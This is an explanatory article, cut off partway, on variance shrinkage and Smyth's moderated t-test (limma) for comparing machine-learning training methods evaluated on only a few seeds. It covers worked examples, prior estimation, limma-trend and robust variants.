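# Variance shrinkage for comparing model evaluation and interpretability scores across few training seeds

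## Why three training runs give an unreliable error bar

Variance shrinkage is a statistical technique for comparing two groups on many measurements at once when each group has only a few members. Statisticians developed it largely for genetics, where an experiment may record the activity of thousands of genes in half a dozen tissue samples. Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they test whether one way of training a neural network beats another. Training is expensive, so they often train each version only two to five times, then score every network on dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) or thousands of features (units or directions inside the network). Each comparison needs an error bar, but an error bar calculated from so few networks is itself a poor estimate. Variance shrinkage makes it more stable by combining each measurement's own variability with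 the variability of all the others.

The repeated trainings differ in their *training seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A *run* is one network trained from one seed. The *arms* are the methods being compared, and a *measure* is any quantity that researchers score in every run, such as a benchmark, an interpretability metric, or one feature's score. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) has a typical design, comparing four variants of a language model with three seeds each. The seeds vary both initial weights and data order. The comparison is repeated across seeds at only one model size because repeating every size would cost too much.

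### From three scores to a p-value

Suppose method A scores 60, 62 and 64 on a benchmark and method B scores 64, 66 and 68 (invented numbers). The means are 4 points apart. An arm's *variance* is the sum of its runs' squared distances from their mean, divided by the number of runs minus one. Here it is 4 in both arms, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, is 2 points. The *standard error* of the difference is the typical amount by which the difference in means would miss its true value over many repeats of the whole experiment. With n runs per arm and a standard deviation s pooled from both arms,

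SE = s × √(2/n),

which comes to 1.63 points. A *t-test* divides the difference by its standard error, so t = 4/1.63 = 2.45. The *p-value* is the probability of a t at least that far from zero, in either direction, when the arms do not truly differ. Here it is 0.07.

Converting t to a p-value requires the *degrees of freedom*, the amount of independent information behind the variance estimate. An arm of three runs has two degrees of freedom, because the runs' differences from their mean sum to zero, so any two determine the third. Two such arms have four in total. If the variance were known exactly, a t of 1.96 would give p = 0.05. With four degrees of freedom, the same p requires a t of 2.78, and with two it requires 4.30.

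Three runs are sometimes enough, if the gap between models is much larger than the scatter between seeds. The new design in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* has a loss about 0.05 lower than the standard model's, and a one-sided t-test gives p = 0.00044. Many gaps are smaller relative to the scatter. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), on networks that compress droplet shapes, also trains every model at three seeds and counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. A difference exactly at that threshold matches the invented case above, where p = 0.07, so the rule is slightly laxer than the usual 5% test. The paper acknowledges that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

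### Which variation an error bar covers

A score can move for several reasons that have nothing to do with the method, and each calls for a different kind of repetition.

| What varies | Question its spread answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Would this network get the same score again? | Sample more answers per question |
| Test questions | Would the gap hold on other questions of the same kind? | Use more questions, and compare arms question by question |
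| Checkpoint | Would the result hold if training had stopped slightly earlier or later? | Average over neighbouring checkpoints |
| Training seed | Would the method do as well if someone trained it again? | Train more runs |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits a score's total variance into data variance, from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, from the different answers a model gives to the same question. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if their scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers cuts that to 2 to 4 points. Averaging over checkpoints can also reduce noise. In one of Wang's examples, averaging each question's outcome over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio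 of difference to standard error from 1.7 to 3.5.

These large gains cost very little, but they make a comparison between two particular networks more precise. A claim about a training method requires an estimate of how much scores vary between training seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats seeds as its units of replication and notes that 200 evaluation questions do not amount to 200 independent seeds.

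The gap between training variance and sampling variance differs greatly between studies. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training seeds of one method score 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, while re-evaluating a fixed network typically moves its score by about 0.006 on the larger test suites. The three seeds have a mean of 0.583 and a standard error of 0.137. Multiplying the standard error by 4.30 gives a textbook 95% interval from just below 0 to 1.17, which covers every possible score on the benchmark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a smaller gap, with training variance roughly twice sampling variance. It reran an unchanged recipe with new seeds to measure the spread that an intervention with no effect would produce.

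Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the sources in 60 runs of small agents that search a grid for a red ball. The runs covered two architectures and 30 seeds, and every finished network played the same 64 maps three more times. For an arm with n seeds, m maps and r evaluations per map, the variance of its mean score on those maps is

σ²(seed)/n + σ²(seed × map)/(nm) + σ²(noise)/(nmr),

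where the middle term reflects that some seeds find particular maps easier than other seeds do. Only n divides all three terms. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the between-seed variance in final success for the agent with memory and 37% for the agent without. Three evaluations instead of one therefore saved little: the seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap fell from 43 to 36. A yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task behaved quite differently. It was 76% evaluation noise, and replaying identical weights changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

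Varying only the seed also misses some of the variance in scores. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) randomised one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the data changed scores most, and initial weights generally contributed less than half as much variance. An error bar over seeds alone therefore supports only a claim about retraining on the same data.

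### How far off the standard deviation can be

For normally distributed scores, the ratio of the estimated variance s² to the true variance σ² is distributed as a chi-squared variable divided by its degrees of freedom. With three runs, the estimated standard deviation s falls between 0.16 and 1.92 times σ in 95% of experiments, a twelvefold range. Pooling two arms of three runs each narrows the range to between 0.35 and 1.67, and pooling two arms of five narrows it to between 0.52 and 1.48. Estimating σ to within 10% takes about 190 degrees of freedom, or nearly a hundred runs in each of two arms.

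This spoils planning as well as testing. The usual formula for the number of seeds per arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ².

*What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, puts its seed-to-seed standard deviation, σ, at 0.05 and calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. It warns that σ has to be the spread between independent runs, not the sampling error of the test set. Someone who estimated σ from three runs could, within that same 95% range, get any answer from 1 to 58 seeds for the 5-point gain. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, but the estimated number of seeds could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 times the right number.

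In the invented comparison, halving the standard deviation to 1 point would double t to 4.9 and reduce p from 0.07 to 0.008. By chance, the pooled standard deviation is half the true value or less in about one comparison in eleven. The t-test allows for this by using a higher threshold of 2.78, which keeps the false positive rate at 5% for any single measure with normally distributed scores. The unreliable standard deviation becomes a problem when someone ranks many measures.

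### Ranking thousands of features

Take 10,000 features, none of which truly differs between two arms of three runs. By arithmetic from the t distribution, about six of them will still show a t beyond 10 in one direction or the other. For a feature with no true difference and ν degrees of freedom, the expected ratio of estimated to true variance, given its t, is

(ν + 1)/(ν + t²).

At t = 10 and ν = 4, that is 5/104, or about 5%. The means of these features differ by only about two true standard errors, which is unremarkable among 10,000 features. They rank at the top because their runs happened to give similar scores.

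If we add one feature with a real difference of five true standard errors and a correctly estimated variance, its t is 5, and about 75 of the null features rank above it. If the variances were known, fewer than one such experiment in a hundred would have any null feature past 5.

Analysts who compare many measures usually try to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the differences they declare real. If 75 truly different features also had a t beyond 5, about half the findings at that cut-off would be false. A stricter cut-off shortens the list but selects more strongly for small variance estimates, since the expected ratio falls as t rises. The test also misses real differences whose variance estimates happened to be large.

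### Pairing runs by seed

Using the same seeds in both arms, and analysing the difference within each seed, can remove noise that the arms share. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the saving for n seeds:

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) × Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between the two arms' scores on the same seed. Zero correlation brings no saving, and negative correlation makes the estimate worse. In Sharma's test case, a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, correlations over 22 shared seeds ran from 0.68 to 0.99.

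Pairing has a price at small n, because three paired differences carry two degrees of freedom where two separate arms of three carry four. The multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, and the correlation has to exceed something between 0.5 and 0.6 before the interval gets any shorter. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, which is reasonable at the 29 runs they recommend but poor advice at three. (Their appendix also overstates the benefit by adding the arms' standard deviations in the unpaired case, when it is the variances that add.)

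Separately trained networks may not reach such correlations. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single initial weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and got nearly as much variability between runs as from all other random sources combined. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. Neither paper measures the correlation between paired arms, but a change of training method is a much bigger perturbation than one bit. The grid-world study allows a rough check, because its two architectures had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If the runs were independent, their differences would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The published interval for the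 paired gap implies about 12 as well, so pairing appears not to have reduced the variance there.

### Why rank and permutation tests do not help

A permutation test avoids estimating a variance by reassigning the arm labels in every possible way and counting how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scores. Even if every run of one arm scores higher than every run of the other, the observed division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/20 = 0.10. Rank tests use the same 20 divisions and have the same minimum.

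For paired seeds, the counterpart is the sign-flip test, which tries every combination of signs for the within-seed differences. Five pairs give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/32 = 0.0625. With four pairs it is 0.125, and *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that even unanimous agreement across its four matched seeds cannot reach 0.05. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that the test also requires the paired scores to be exchangeable, or the differences to be independent and symmetric about zero, and that equal means alone are not enough.

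In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) trained two networks for each of five seeds, one on correct labels and one on randomly shuffled labels, with the same initial weights and data order, and scored the geometric structure of their weights. The correct-label network scored higher on all five seeds, by an average of 6.5 standard deviations of the paired differences. Despite this clear effect, the two-sided sign-flip p was 0.0625, the smallest possible with five seeds, and correcting for seven comparisons raised it to 0.4375. An ordinary t-test on the same five differences would give a p near 0.0001 before any correction, but it assumes normality and relies on a variance estimate with four degrees of freedom.

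With a thousand measures, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value must be 0.00005 or lower. A permutation test needs at least 16 paired seeds, or nine runs in each arm, to reach that threshold, however large the effect. Analysts can get finer p-values by pooling the reshuffled results of all measures, but then they are already using some measures to judge others.

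### What the other measures can add

Shrinkage uses the other measures to help judge each measure's variance. Suppose an experiment has 500 measures on a common scale, most with an estimated standard deviation near 1 point, and one has an estimate of 0.3. If all 500 had the same true standard deviation of 1, about seven estimates would fall below 0.3 by chance with two arms of three runs each. An analyst who saw only that one measure would have to accept 0.3, but the other measures give good reason to suspect it is too low and to use a value between 0.3 and 1.

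How far to move each variance estimate toward the common value depends on how much the true variances differ across measures, which can also be estimated from the full collection. If the 500 estimates vary no more than expected from sampling error with six runs each, the true variances must be nearly equal, and each estimate should move most of the way to the common value. If they vary much more than that, some measures really are less variable than others, and each estimate should stay closer to its original value. Either way, shrinkage doesn't change the difference in means, which still rests on three runs per arm.

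## The moderated t-test, derived and worked

To decide how far to move each variance, an analyst needs a model of how the true variances differ across measures. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, introduced the model that became standard in genetics. He developed it for microarrays, chips that measure gene activity, building on an earlier model by Ingrid Lönnstedt and Terry Speed. The resulting *moderated t-test* uses a shrunken variance for each measure and has more degrees of freedom than an ordinary t-test. The algebra is the same whether the measures are genes in tissue samples or benchmarks in training runs.

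### A distribution for the true variances

For one measure, let σ² be the true between-seed variance, s² the estimate pooled from both arms, and d its degrees of freedom (4 for two arms of three runs). As before, for normal scores,

d × s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

This describes how the estimate scatters around a fixed true variance, and the ordinary t-test needs nothing more. Smyth adds a second distribution, which describes how the true variances scatter across measures:

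d0 × s0²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d0 degrees of freedom.

Statisticians call this an inverse chi-squared prior, because σ² is in the denominator. The *prior variance* s0² sets the typical size of the true variances, and the *prior degrees of freedom* d0 set how closely they cluster. With s0 = 0.5 points and d0 = 6, 95% of measures have a true standard deviation between 0.32 and 1.10 points. Raising d0 to 60 narrows that range to 0.42–0.61 points.

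This prior is convenient because it has the same mathematical form as the sampling distribution, so the two combine into a simple formula. Nothing about genes or neural networks requires this shape, and later methods allow other shapes or let s0² vary between measures.

### The shrunken variance

The combination is easiest in terms of the precision, τ = 1/σ². Leaving out constants, the prior density of τ is

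τ^(d0/2 − 1) × exp(−τ × d0 s0²/2),

and the probability of observing s², given τ, is proportional to

τ^(d/2) × exp(−τ × d s²/2).

Bayes' rule multiplies them. The exponents add, which gives

τ^((d0 + d)/2 − 1) × exp(−τ × (d0 s0² + d s²)/2).

This has the same form as the prior, with d0 + d in place of d0 and d0 s0² + d s² in place of d0 s0². Given the observed s², then, (d0 s0² + d s²)/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d0 + d degrees of freedom. The expected precision is (d0 + d)/(d0 s0² + d s²), and its reciprocal is the shrunken variance:

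s̃² = (d0 s0² + d s²)/(d0 + d).

This is an average of the prior variance and the measure's own variance, weighted by their degrees of freedom. In effect, d0 is the amount of evidence that the other measures contribute. With d = 4 and d0 = 6, the prior gets 60% of the weight.

The prior's weight varies across real gene experiments. In one of Smyth's examples, which used four microarrays to compare mutant and normal zebrafish, d was 3 and d0 was 4.17, so the prior took 58% of the weight. His other example compared eight mice lacking a gene with eight normal mice. There d was 14 for most genes and d0 was 3.7, so the prior took only 21%. *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions* (Ignatiadis and Sen, 2023) reports a case with d = 4, the same as two arms of three runs. The estimated d0 across 439,918 sites where cells attach chemical marks to DNA was 3.96, so the weight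 was split almost evenly.

### Why the degrees of freedom add up

Let D be the difference in means between two arms of n runs each. The moderated t is the ordinary formula with s̃ in place of s:

t̃ = D/(s̃ × √(2/n)).

Suppose that the arms do not truly differ. For normal scores, the difference in means is independent of the variance estimate. Given σ, then, Z = D/(σ√(2/n)) is a standard normal variable, whatever value s² takes. Dividing top and bottom of t̃ by σ gives

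t̃ = Z/(s̃/σ).

For the denominator, we already know that, given s², (d0 + d) × s̃²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d0 + d degrees of freedom. So t̃ is a standard normal variable divided by the square root of the ratio of an independent chi-squared variable to its degrees of freedom. By definition, it follows a t distribution with d0 + d degrees of freedom.

The argument holds for every value of s², so t̃ is independent of s² under the model. A measure can no longer rank at the top merely because its scores happened to be close across runs, as the null features with t beyond 10 did.

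When d0 = 0, the moderated t is the ordinary t. As d0 goes to infinity, every measure's variance estimate approaches the same value, so the test ranks measures only by the size of their difference.

### Two measures, worked

An invented experiment has three runs per arm, with d0 = 6 and s0 = 0.5 points. Measure A has a small difference between arms, and its three runs within each arm are unusually similar. Measure B has a difference four times as large, but its runs vary much more within each arm.

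| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, D | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Estimated standard deviation, s | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary t, 4 degrees of freedom | 4.90 | 2.45 |
| Ordinary p | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| Shrunken variance, s̃² | (1.5 + 0.04)/10 = 0.154 | (1.5 + 2.56)/10 = 0.406 |
| Shrunken standard deviation, s̃ | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Moderated t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.25 | 3.08 |
| Moderated p | 0.24 | 0.012 |
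| Ordinary 95% interval | 0.17 to 0.63 | −0.21 to 3.41 |
| Moderated 95% interval | −0.31 to 1.11 | 0.44 to 2.76 |

The order of the two measures reverses. Under this prior, only about one measure in 250 would have an estimated standard deviation below 0.1 points, and such a low estimate would most likely be due to chance. Given A's data, the model implies a 95% probability that the true standard deviation is between 0.27 and 0.69 points, well above the observed 0.1.

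Both changes to the test lower B's p-value. The smaller standard deviation raises t from 2.45 to 3.08, which would give p = 0.037 with four degrees of freedom. The six extra degrees of freedom lower p to 0.012. They also lower the t threshold for p = 0.05 from 2.78 to 2.23, so the interval gets shorter for any measure with s above 0.36, or about 73% of measures under this prior.

The shrunken variance can also be written as a constant added to the measure's own variance, then rescaled:

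s̃² = d/(d0 + d) × (s² + (d0/d) × s0²).

Here the constant is 0.375, which makes little difference to a variance of 4 but dominates one of 0.01. It also keeps s̃ from falling below 0.39, however closely the runs agree, so no difference smaller than 0.70 points can reach p = 0.05. This limit is sensible if true standard deviations near 0.1 do not occur. But if a few measures really are that stable, the test will miss small but real differences in them, because the prior gives such low variances almost no probability.

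The same reordering appears in the zebrafish data. Among Smyth's 30 top-ranked genes, the largest ordinary t is 39.1, for a gene whose four readings were nearly identical. Its moderated t is 12.4, which ranks it sixteenth. Another gene, with a larger difference but much more scatter, has an ordinary t of 9.2 in absolute value and a moderated t of 13.0, which ranks it eleventh. The mutation is in the gene BMP2. The moderated t ranks the array's two copies of BMP2 first and second, and two copies of a gene that BMP2 is known to act on third and fourth. Neither the ordinary t nor the raw difference puts those four first.

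*Hierarchical Models*, a teaching example from genomicsclass, has three samples per group, like the invented case, and 16 genes that experimenters deliberately made different between groups. Six of the ten genes with the largest ordinary t were false positives, compared with two of the ten with the largest moderated t.

### What the 5% refers to

Both tests have a 5% false positive rate when the scores are normal and the prior is right, but their false positives are distributed differently. The ordinary t-test has a 5% rate at every *true* variance, though its rate changes with the estimated standard deviation, s. In the invented experiment, it would give false positives for about half of all null measures with s = 0.1 and only 0.6% of those with s = 0.8. Ignatiadis and Sen prove that the ordinary test's error rate can get arbitrarily close to 100% for small observed variances.

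Under the model, the moderated test has a 5% error rate at each *observed* variance, whether s is 0.1 or 0.8. The rate varies with the true variance, averaging 5% over all measures. By numerical integration, a null measure with a true standard deviation of 1.0, twice s0, comes out significant about 13% of the time. With a true standard deviation of 0.35, the rate is about 0.6%.

This trade suits someone who is screening thousands of features and mainly wants a list with few false findings. It is less suitable for a paper that relies on a single named benchmark. If that benchmark is known to be noisier than the rest, the test's false positive rate on it will be higher than stated, and the ordinary t-test or more runs would be safer.

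### Estimating d0 and s0² from the log variances

So far we have assumed values for d0 and s0². In practice the analyst estimates them from the observed variances of all measures, which is the *empirical Bayes* part of the method. Under the model, the observed variances follow a scaled F distribution, the distribution of a ratio of two chi-squared variables. Smyth estimates d0 and s0² by matching the mean and spread of the log variances to their theoretical values. Logs are the better choice because the raw variances have a finite spread only when d0 is above 4, and the estimate for the DNA-marking data was 3.96. The log variances have a finite mean and spread at any d0, and they are closer to normal.

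On the log scale, the two sources of variation add. The formulas use the digamma function ψ, which is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and the trigamma function ψ′, which is the derivative of ψ:

mean of log s² = log s0² + ψ(d/2) − log(d/2) − ψ(d0/2) + log(d0/2),

variance of log s² = ψ′(d/2) + ψ′(d0/2).

In the second formula, ψ′(d/2) is the variance due to sampling error, which depends only on the number of runs, and ψ′(d0/2) is the variance of the true log variances. To estimate d0, the analyst subtracts ψ′(d/2) from the variance of the observed log variances and solves for the d0 that makes ψ′(d0/2) equal the remainder.

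Suppose a large experiment with d = 4 gives log variances with a mean of −1.481 and a variance of 1.040. Sampling error accounts for ψ′(2) = 0.645 of that variance, and the remaining 0.395 estimates ψ′(d0/2). The trigamma function ψ′ has no standard inverse, so Smyth solves for d0/2 by Newton's method, starting from 0.5 + 1/0.395 = 3.03. One step reaches 3.00, so d0 = 6. We then get log s0² from the mean by adding 0.270 to correct for the downward bias of log variances at d = 4 and subtracting 0.176 to correct for the prior's skew. The result is −1.386, so s0² = 0.25 and s0 = 0.5.

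The estimator also handles missing scores, because d can differ between measures. If a failed evaluation leaves a measure with only one score in each arm, that measure has d = 0 and its variance estimate is the prior variance.

### When d0 is infinite

Sometimes the log variances vary no more than they would from sampling error alone, which for d = 4 means an observed variance of 0.645 or below. The remainder is then zero or negative, and no finite d0 fits, because ψ′(d0/2) is positive for every finite d0 and approaches zero as d0 grows. In this case Smyth sets d0 to infinity, which gives every measure the same variance.

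Taken literally, an infinite d0 would mean that the common variance is known exactly. Smyth's R package limma avoids this by capping the degrees of freedom at the sum of d over all measures, which is the number full pooling would provide. With ten benchmarks and d = 4 for each, a test can use at most 40 degrees of freedom, however large d0 is. Replying to Ziebell in *fitFDist() shows poor fit if df1=1*, Smyth confirmed that limma sets the infinite value deliberately but does not use it to calculate p-values.

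In this case, limma now sets s0² to the plain average of the variances instead of using the 2004 paper's formula. That formula applies the full correction for the bias of log variances, although the logs vary less than the correction assumes. If all the observed variances at d = 4 were equal, it would return 1.31 times their common value. limma made the change in January 2017, according to a comment in code that statOmics adapted from it. *Source code for pylimma.squeeze_var* (Mulvey, 2026) follows the newer rule.

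In R, limma's eBayes function carries out the whole procedure (Smyth, 2026, *Package 'limma'*). In Python, pylimma has a port of eBayes (Mulvey, 2026, *Source code for pylimma.ebayes*), and inmoose has another version of the variance-shrinking step.

### Why the differences stay as they are

The intervals for A and B changed in width but stayed centred at 0.4 and 1.6, because the moderated t-test does not shrink the estimated differences. A fully Bayesian analysis would also put a prior on the true differences, which would pull the estimates toward zero. *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing* (2025) explains that this approach is called *partially Bayes* because only the variances have a prior, and empirical because that prior is estimated from the data. David Cox introduced the partially Bayes idea in 1975.

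Smyth's full model includes a prior on the differences. It assumes that some share p of the genes truly differ, and that their differences are normal with a variance proportional to σ². From this he derives the odds that a given gene truly differs. These extra quantities are hard to estimate. Every gene helps estimate d0 and s0², but only the genes that truly differ help estimate the size of the differences, and nobody knows which those are. Smyth found the estimates unstable enough that he advised users to choose p themselves, suggesting a small value such as 0.01.

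The moderated t needs neither a prior on the differences nor a guess about how many features changed. It also gives the same ranking as the odds, provided that all measures have the same number of runs, because the odds always increase with the absolute value of t̃. The moderated t is therefore enough for an analyst who wants to know which features changed most convincingly.

Another advantage, according to Ignatiadis and Sen, is that intervals from the moderated test stay centred on the raw estimate, whereas shrinking the differences would bias the estimate of what the experiment was meant to measure. They also note that the method assumes a measure's variance is unrelated to the size of its true difference, and show that the method's false positive guarantees largely hold when this assumption fails.

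The moderated test makes B's error bar more reliable, but it leaves the observed differences unchanged and so doesn't correct for selection. If B's difference of 1.6 points is the largest of 500, it probably overstates the true difference, because measures whose errors inflated their differences are more likely to rank first.

### Ten benchmarks and ten thousand features

Smyth treats d0 and s0² as known once estimated, because thousands of genes determine them precisely. A study with ten benchmarks has too few for this. In the example above, true differences between measures added only 0.395 to a sampling variance of 0.645. The estimate of that addition comes from the variance of ten numbers, which is itself very uncertain.

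The table gives the standard error of the estimated remainder for different numbers of measures, and the values of d0 that correspond to two standard errors on either side of the remainder's true value, 0.395. These figures are for independent measures that follow the model exactly. Benchmarks scored on the same runs are usually correlated, so a real study would estimate the remainder less precisely.

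| Number of measures | Standard error of the remainder | Range of d0 (true value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 2.1 to infinity |
| 100 | 0.17 | 3.6 to 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 4.9 to 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 5.6 to 6.5 |

With ten measures, the standard error is larger than the quantity to be estimated. In roughly a quarter of such experiments, the sample variance of the log variances would fall below 0.645 by chance, and the software would report an infinite d0 although the true value is 6. Conversely, if all ten true variances were equal, about one experiment in seven would still give a d0 of 6 or less. More runs help only a little, since the standard error for ten measures is still 0.34 with five runs per arm.

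An infinite d0 does the most harm to the noisiest benchmark, because it replaces that benchmark's variance with the average of all ten, with 40 degrees of freedom. If the benchmark's true standard deviation is 1.0 and the others follow the same prior as before, it will show a false difference in about one experiment in five. The quietest benchmarks almost never show one, so the average false positive rate stays close to 5%. The average rate is further off at stricter thresholds, and at p = 0.005, the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, it is about twice what it should be.

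Smyth is more encouraging about small numbers of genes. In *LIMMA on RT-PCR data* (2013), he put the theoretical minimum for any benefit at three genes and the practical minimum at four. In his answer to *Using limma on a very low amount of genes*, he said his group uses limma with half a dozen genes, but that its advantage over ordinary t-tests shrinks as the number of genes falls. With one or two genes, limma returns the ordinary t-test.

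His 2013 demonstration is a poor guide to training runs, however, because each of its four simulated genes had 83 degrees of freedom. Every variance was already well estimated, so there was little sampling error to hide real differences in variance between genes, and little need for shrinkage. The true variances were equal, which makes the correct d0 infinite, but limma still estimated it at 32.6. The error was cautious, since it gave each gene about 116 degrees of freedom instead of the 332 that pooling would have justified.

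Aaron Lun posted a simulation closer to the case of a few runs in *Limma validity for only hundreds of genes/metabolites*, in reply to iglezer. He generated 150 features in two groups of four, with no true differences and a true d0 of 10, and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-values were uniform, as they should be, even though the estimates of d0 and s0² were imprecise. This is good evidence that moderately wrong estimates do not distort the overall error rate. But his histogram pools the p-values of all features, so it cannot show whether one noisy measure has too many false positives. He also used fifteen times as many features as there would be in an evaluation with ten benchmarks.

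The formal guarantees also depend on having many measures. Analysts usually turn p-values into a list of findings with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the cut-off to keep the false discovery rate below a chosen level. With ordinary t-tests on independent, normally distributed measures, the procedure controls this rate for any number of measures. When the prior is estimated from the data, Ignatiadis and Sen prove control only in the limit of many measures, and for a more flexible prior than Smyth's. In *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*, Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026) say a similar proof should be possible for limma's own estimates, but they know of no published one. They construct a variant with a guarantee for finite numbers of independent measures.

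With only a handful of benchmarks, it makes more sense to treat d0 as an assumption and vary it. With s0 held at 0.5, measure B has p = 0.034 at d0 = 2, p = 0.012 at d0 = 6, and p = 0.0003 at infinite d0 with the 40 degrees of freedom that ten benchmarks allow. Measure A's p-values for the same three settings are 0.15, 0.24 and 0.33. B stays below 0.05 and A stays above it, so a reader could accept both results at that threshold without knowing d0. But B's p-value varies a hundredfold, and whether B remains significant after a correction for ten tests depends on d0, which can't be estimated from ten benchmarks.

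## Methods that relax the single shared prior

The moderated t-test assumes that the true variances of all measures come from one inverse chi-squared distribution. It also assumes normal scores and, for each measure, the same variance in both arms. Later methods drop one or more of these assumptions, and most of them arrive at a p-value in the same way. If the true standard deviation σ of a measure were known, its p-value would be

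2Φ(−|D|/(σ√(2/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When σ is unknown, an analyst can average this expression over all possible values of σ, weighting each by its probability given the observed variance s². Ignatiadis and Sen show that with an inverse chi-squared prior, this average is exactly the moderated t-test's p-value. But the average makes sense for any prior. If the prior is right, null measures have uniform p-values at every observed variance.

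### Separate variances and one pooled variance

At one extreme, the ordinary t-test shares no information between measures. If scores are normal, it is exact for each measure without any assumption about how variances differ. But with many tests, it requires a very large t-statistic. At p = 0.00005, the Bonferroni threshold for a thousand measures, comparing two arms of three runs each requires a t of 18.5, versus 6.8 for a moderated test with d0 = 6 and 4.1 for a test with a known variance.

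At the other extreme, an analyst averages the variances of all measures and treats the result as the known variance of each. This gives the lowest threshold, but it is valid only if all the true variances are equal. Suppose half the null measures have a true variance of 1 and the other half have a true variance of 10, so the pooled variance is 5.5. At p < 0.05, the noisy half gives false positives 15% of the time and the quiet half almost never does, for an average of 7%. At p < 0.001, the average is 0.7%, seven times the nominal rate, and nearly all of these false positives come from the noisy half.

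### A prior variance that follows the mean score

In many gene experiments, a gene's variance changes smoothly with its average reading. A single prior variance is then too high for some genes and too low for others. An option in limma called limma-trend replaces the single value with a curve. Nandy, Ling and Ignatiadis (2026), in *How does limma-trend work?*, set out its steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the log variances as a function of each measure's mean score over all runs. With 30 or more measures, limma's curve has four coefficients. Its exponential is the trend variance at that mean score.
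2. Divide each observed variance by its trend variance, and estimate d0 and s0² from these ratios.
3. Calculate the shrunken variance as before, but multiply s0² by the measure's trend variance. Test with d0 + d degrees of freedom.

The curve helps by explaining some of the differences between true variances, which leaves less variation for the prior to cover. In the earlier worked example, the true log variances had a spread of 0.395, which gave d0 = 6. If a curve explained half of that spread, d0 would rise to about 11. On one dataset of 15,735 genes with three degrees of freedom each, Nandy and colleagues got 2 findings from ordinary t-tests, none from the untrended moderated test and 133 from limma-trend. Nobody knows how many of the 133 are real, so the comparison shows that the choice of test can change the results a lot, but not which test is more accurate.

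The second step matters as much as the first. MAP, a method for protein data, takes the value on the fitted curve as each measure's exact variance, which amounts to pooling along the curve. In simulations, it produced far too many false findings whenever the true variances scattered around the curve.

Using the mean score also creates a problem that the untrended test doesn't have. The mean comes from the same runs as the difference D, so conditioning on it could distort the test. Nandy and colleagues prove that it does no harm if the mean is uncorrelated with D, given the true parameters. For two arms, the average over all runs meets this condition:

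Cov(mean of A − mean of B, mean of all runs) = σ²/N − σ²/N = 0,

where N is the total number of runs. The average of the two arm means does not meet it when the arms differ in size. With 2 runs in one arm and 10 in the other, its covariance with D is 0.2σ². MAnorm2, a package for a type of genetic sequencing data, uses this average, and in simulations with unequal groups its false discovery rate went well above the target. An analyst who has lost a run from one arm should therefore average all the remaining scores directly.

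The horizontal axis can use a summary other than the mean score. Protein researchers use the number of peptides (protein fragments) measured for each protein, since more peptides give more stable readings. For benchmarks, the number of test questions might serve the same purpose. A summary that doesn't depend on the scores also avoids the problem of correlation with D.

If limma-trend's curve of variance against mean score and its inverse chi-squared prior are both correct, its p-values under the null hypothesis are uniform given the observed variance and mean score. Benchmarks with low and high average scores then have the same false positive rate, even if low scores are much noisier.

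### Measures that are unusually variable

A few very noisy measures can widen the spread of the log variances, which lowers the estimate of d0 and reduces the benefit of shrinkage for every other measure. The noisy measures' own variances shrink toward a value far too low for them, which can produce false findings. *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes* (Phipson, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a mouse experiment where this happened to sex-linked genes because the samples differed by sex, which was not part of the comparison.

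Their method changes how limma estimates the prior, then reduces its weight for the noisiest measures:

1. Reset the lowest 5% of variances to the value at the 5% point, and the highest 10% to the value at the 90% point. Statisticians call this Winsorizing.
2. Choose the d0 and s0² for which an F distribution, cut off in the same way, matches the mean and spread of the logs.
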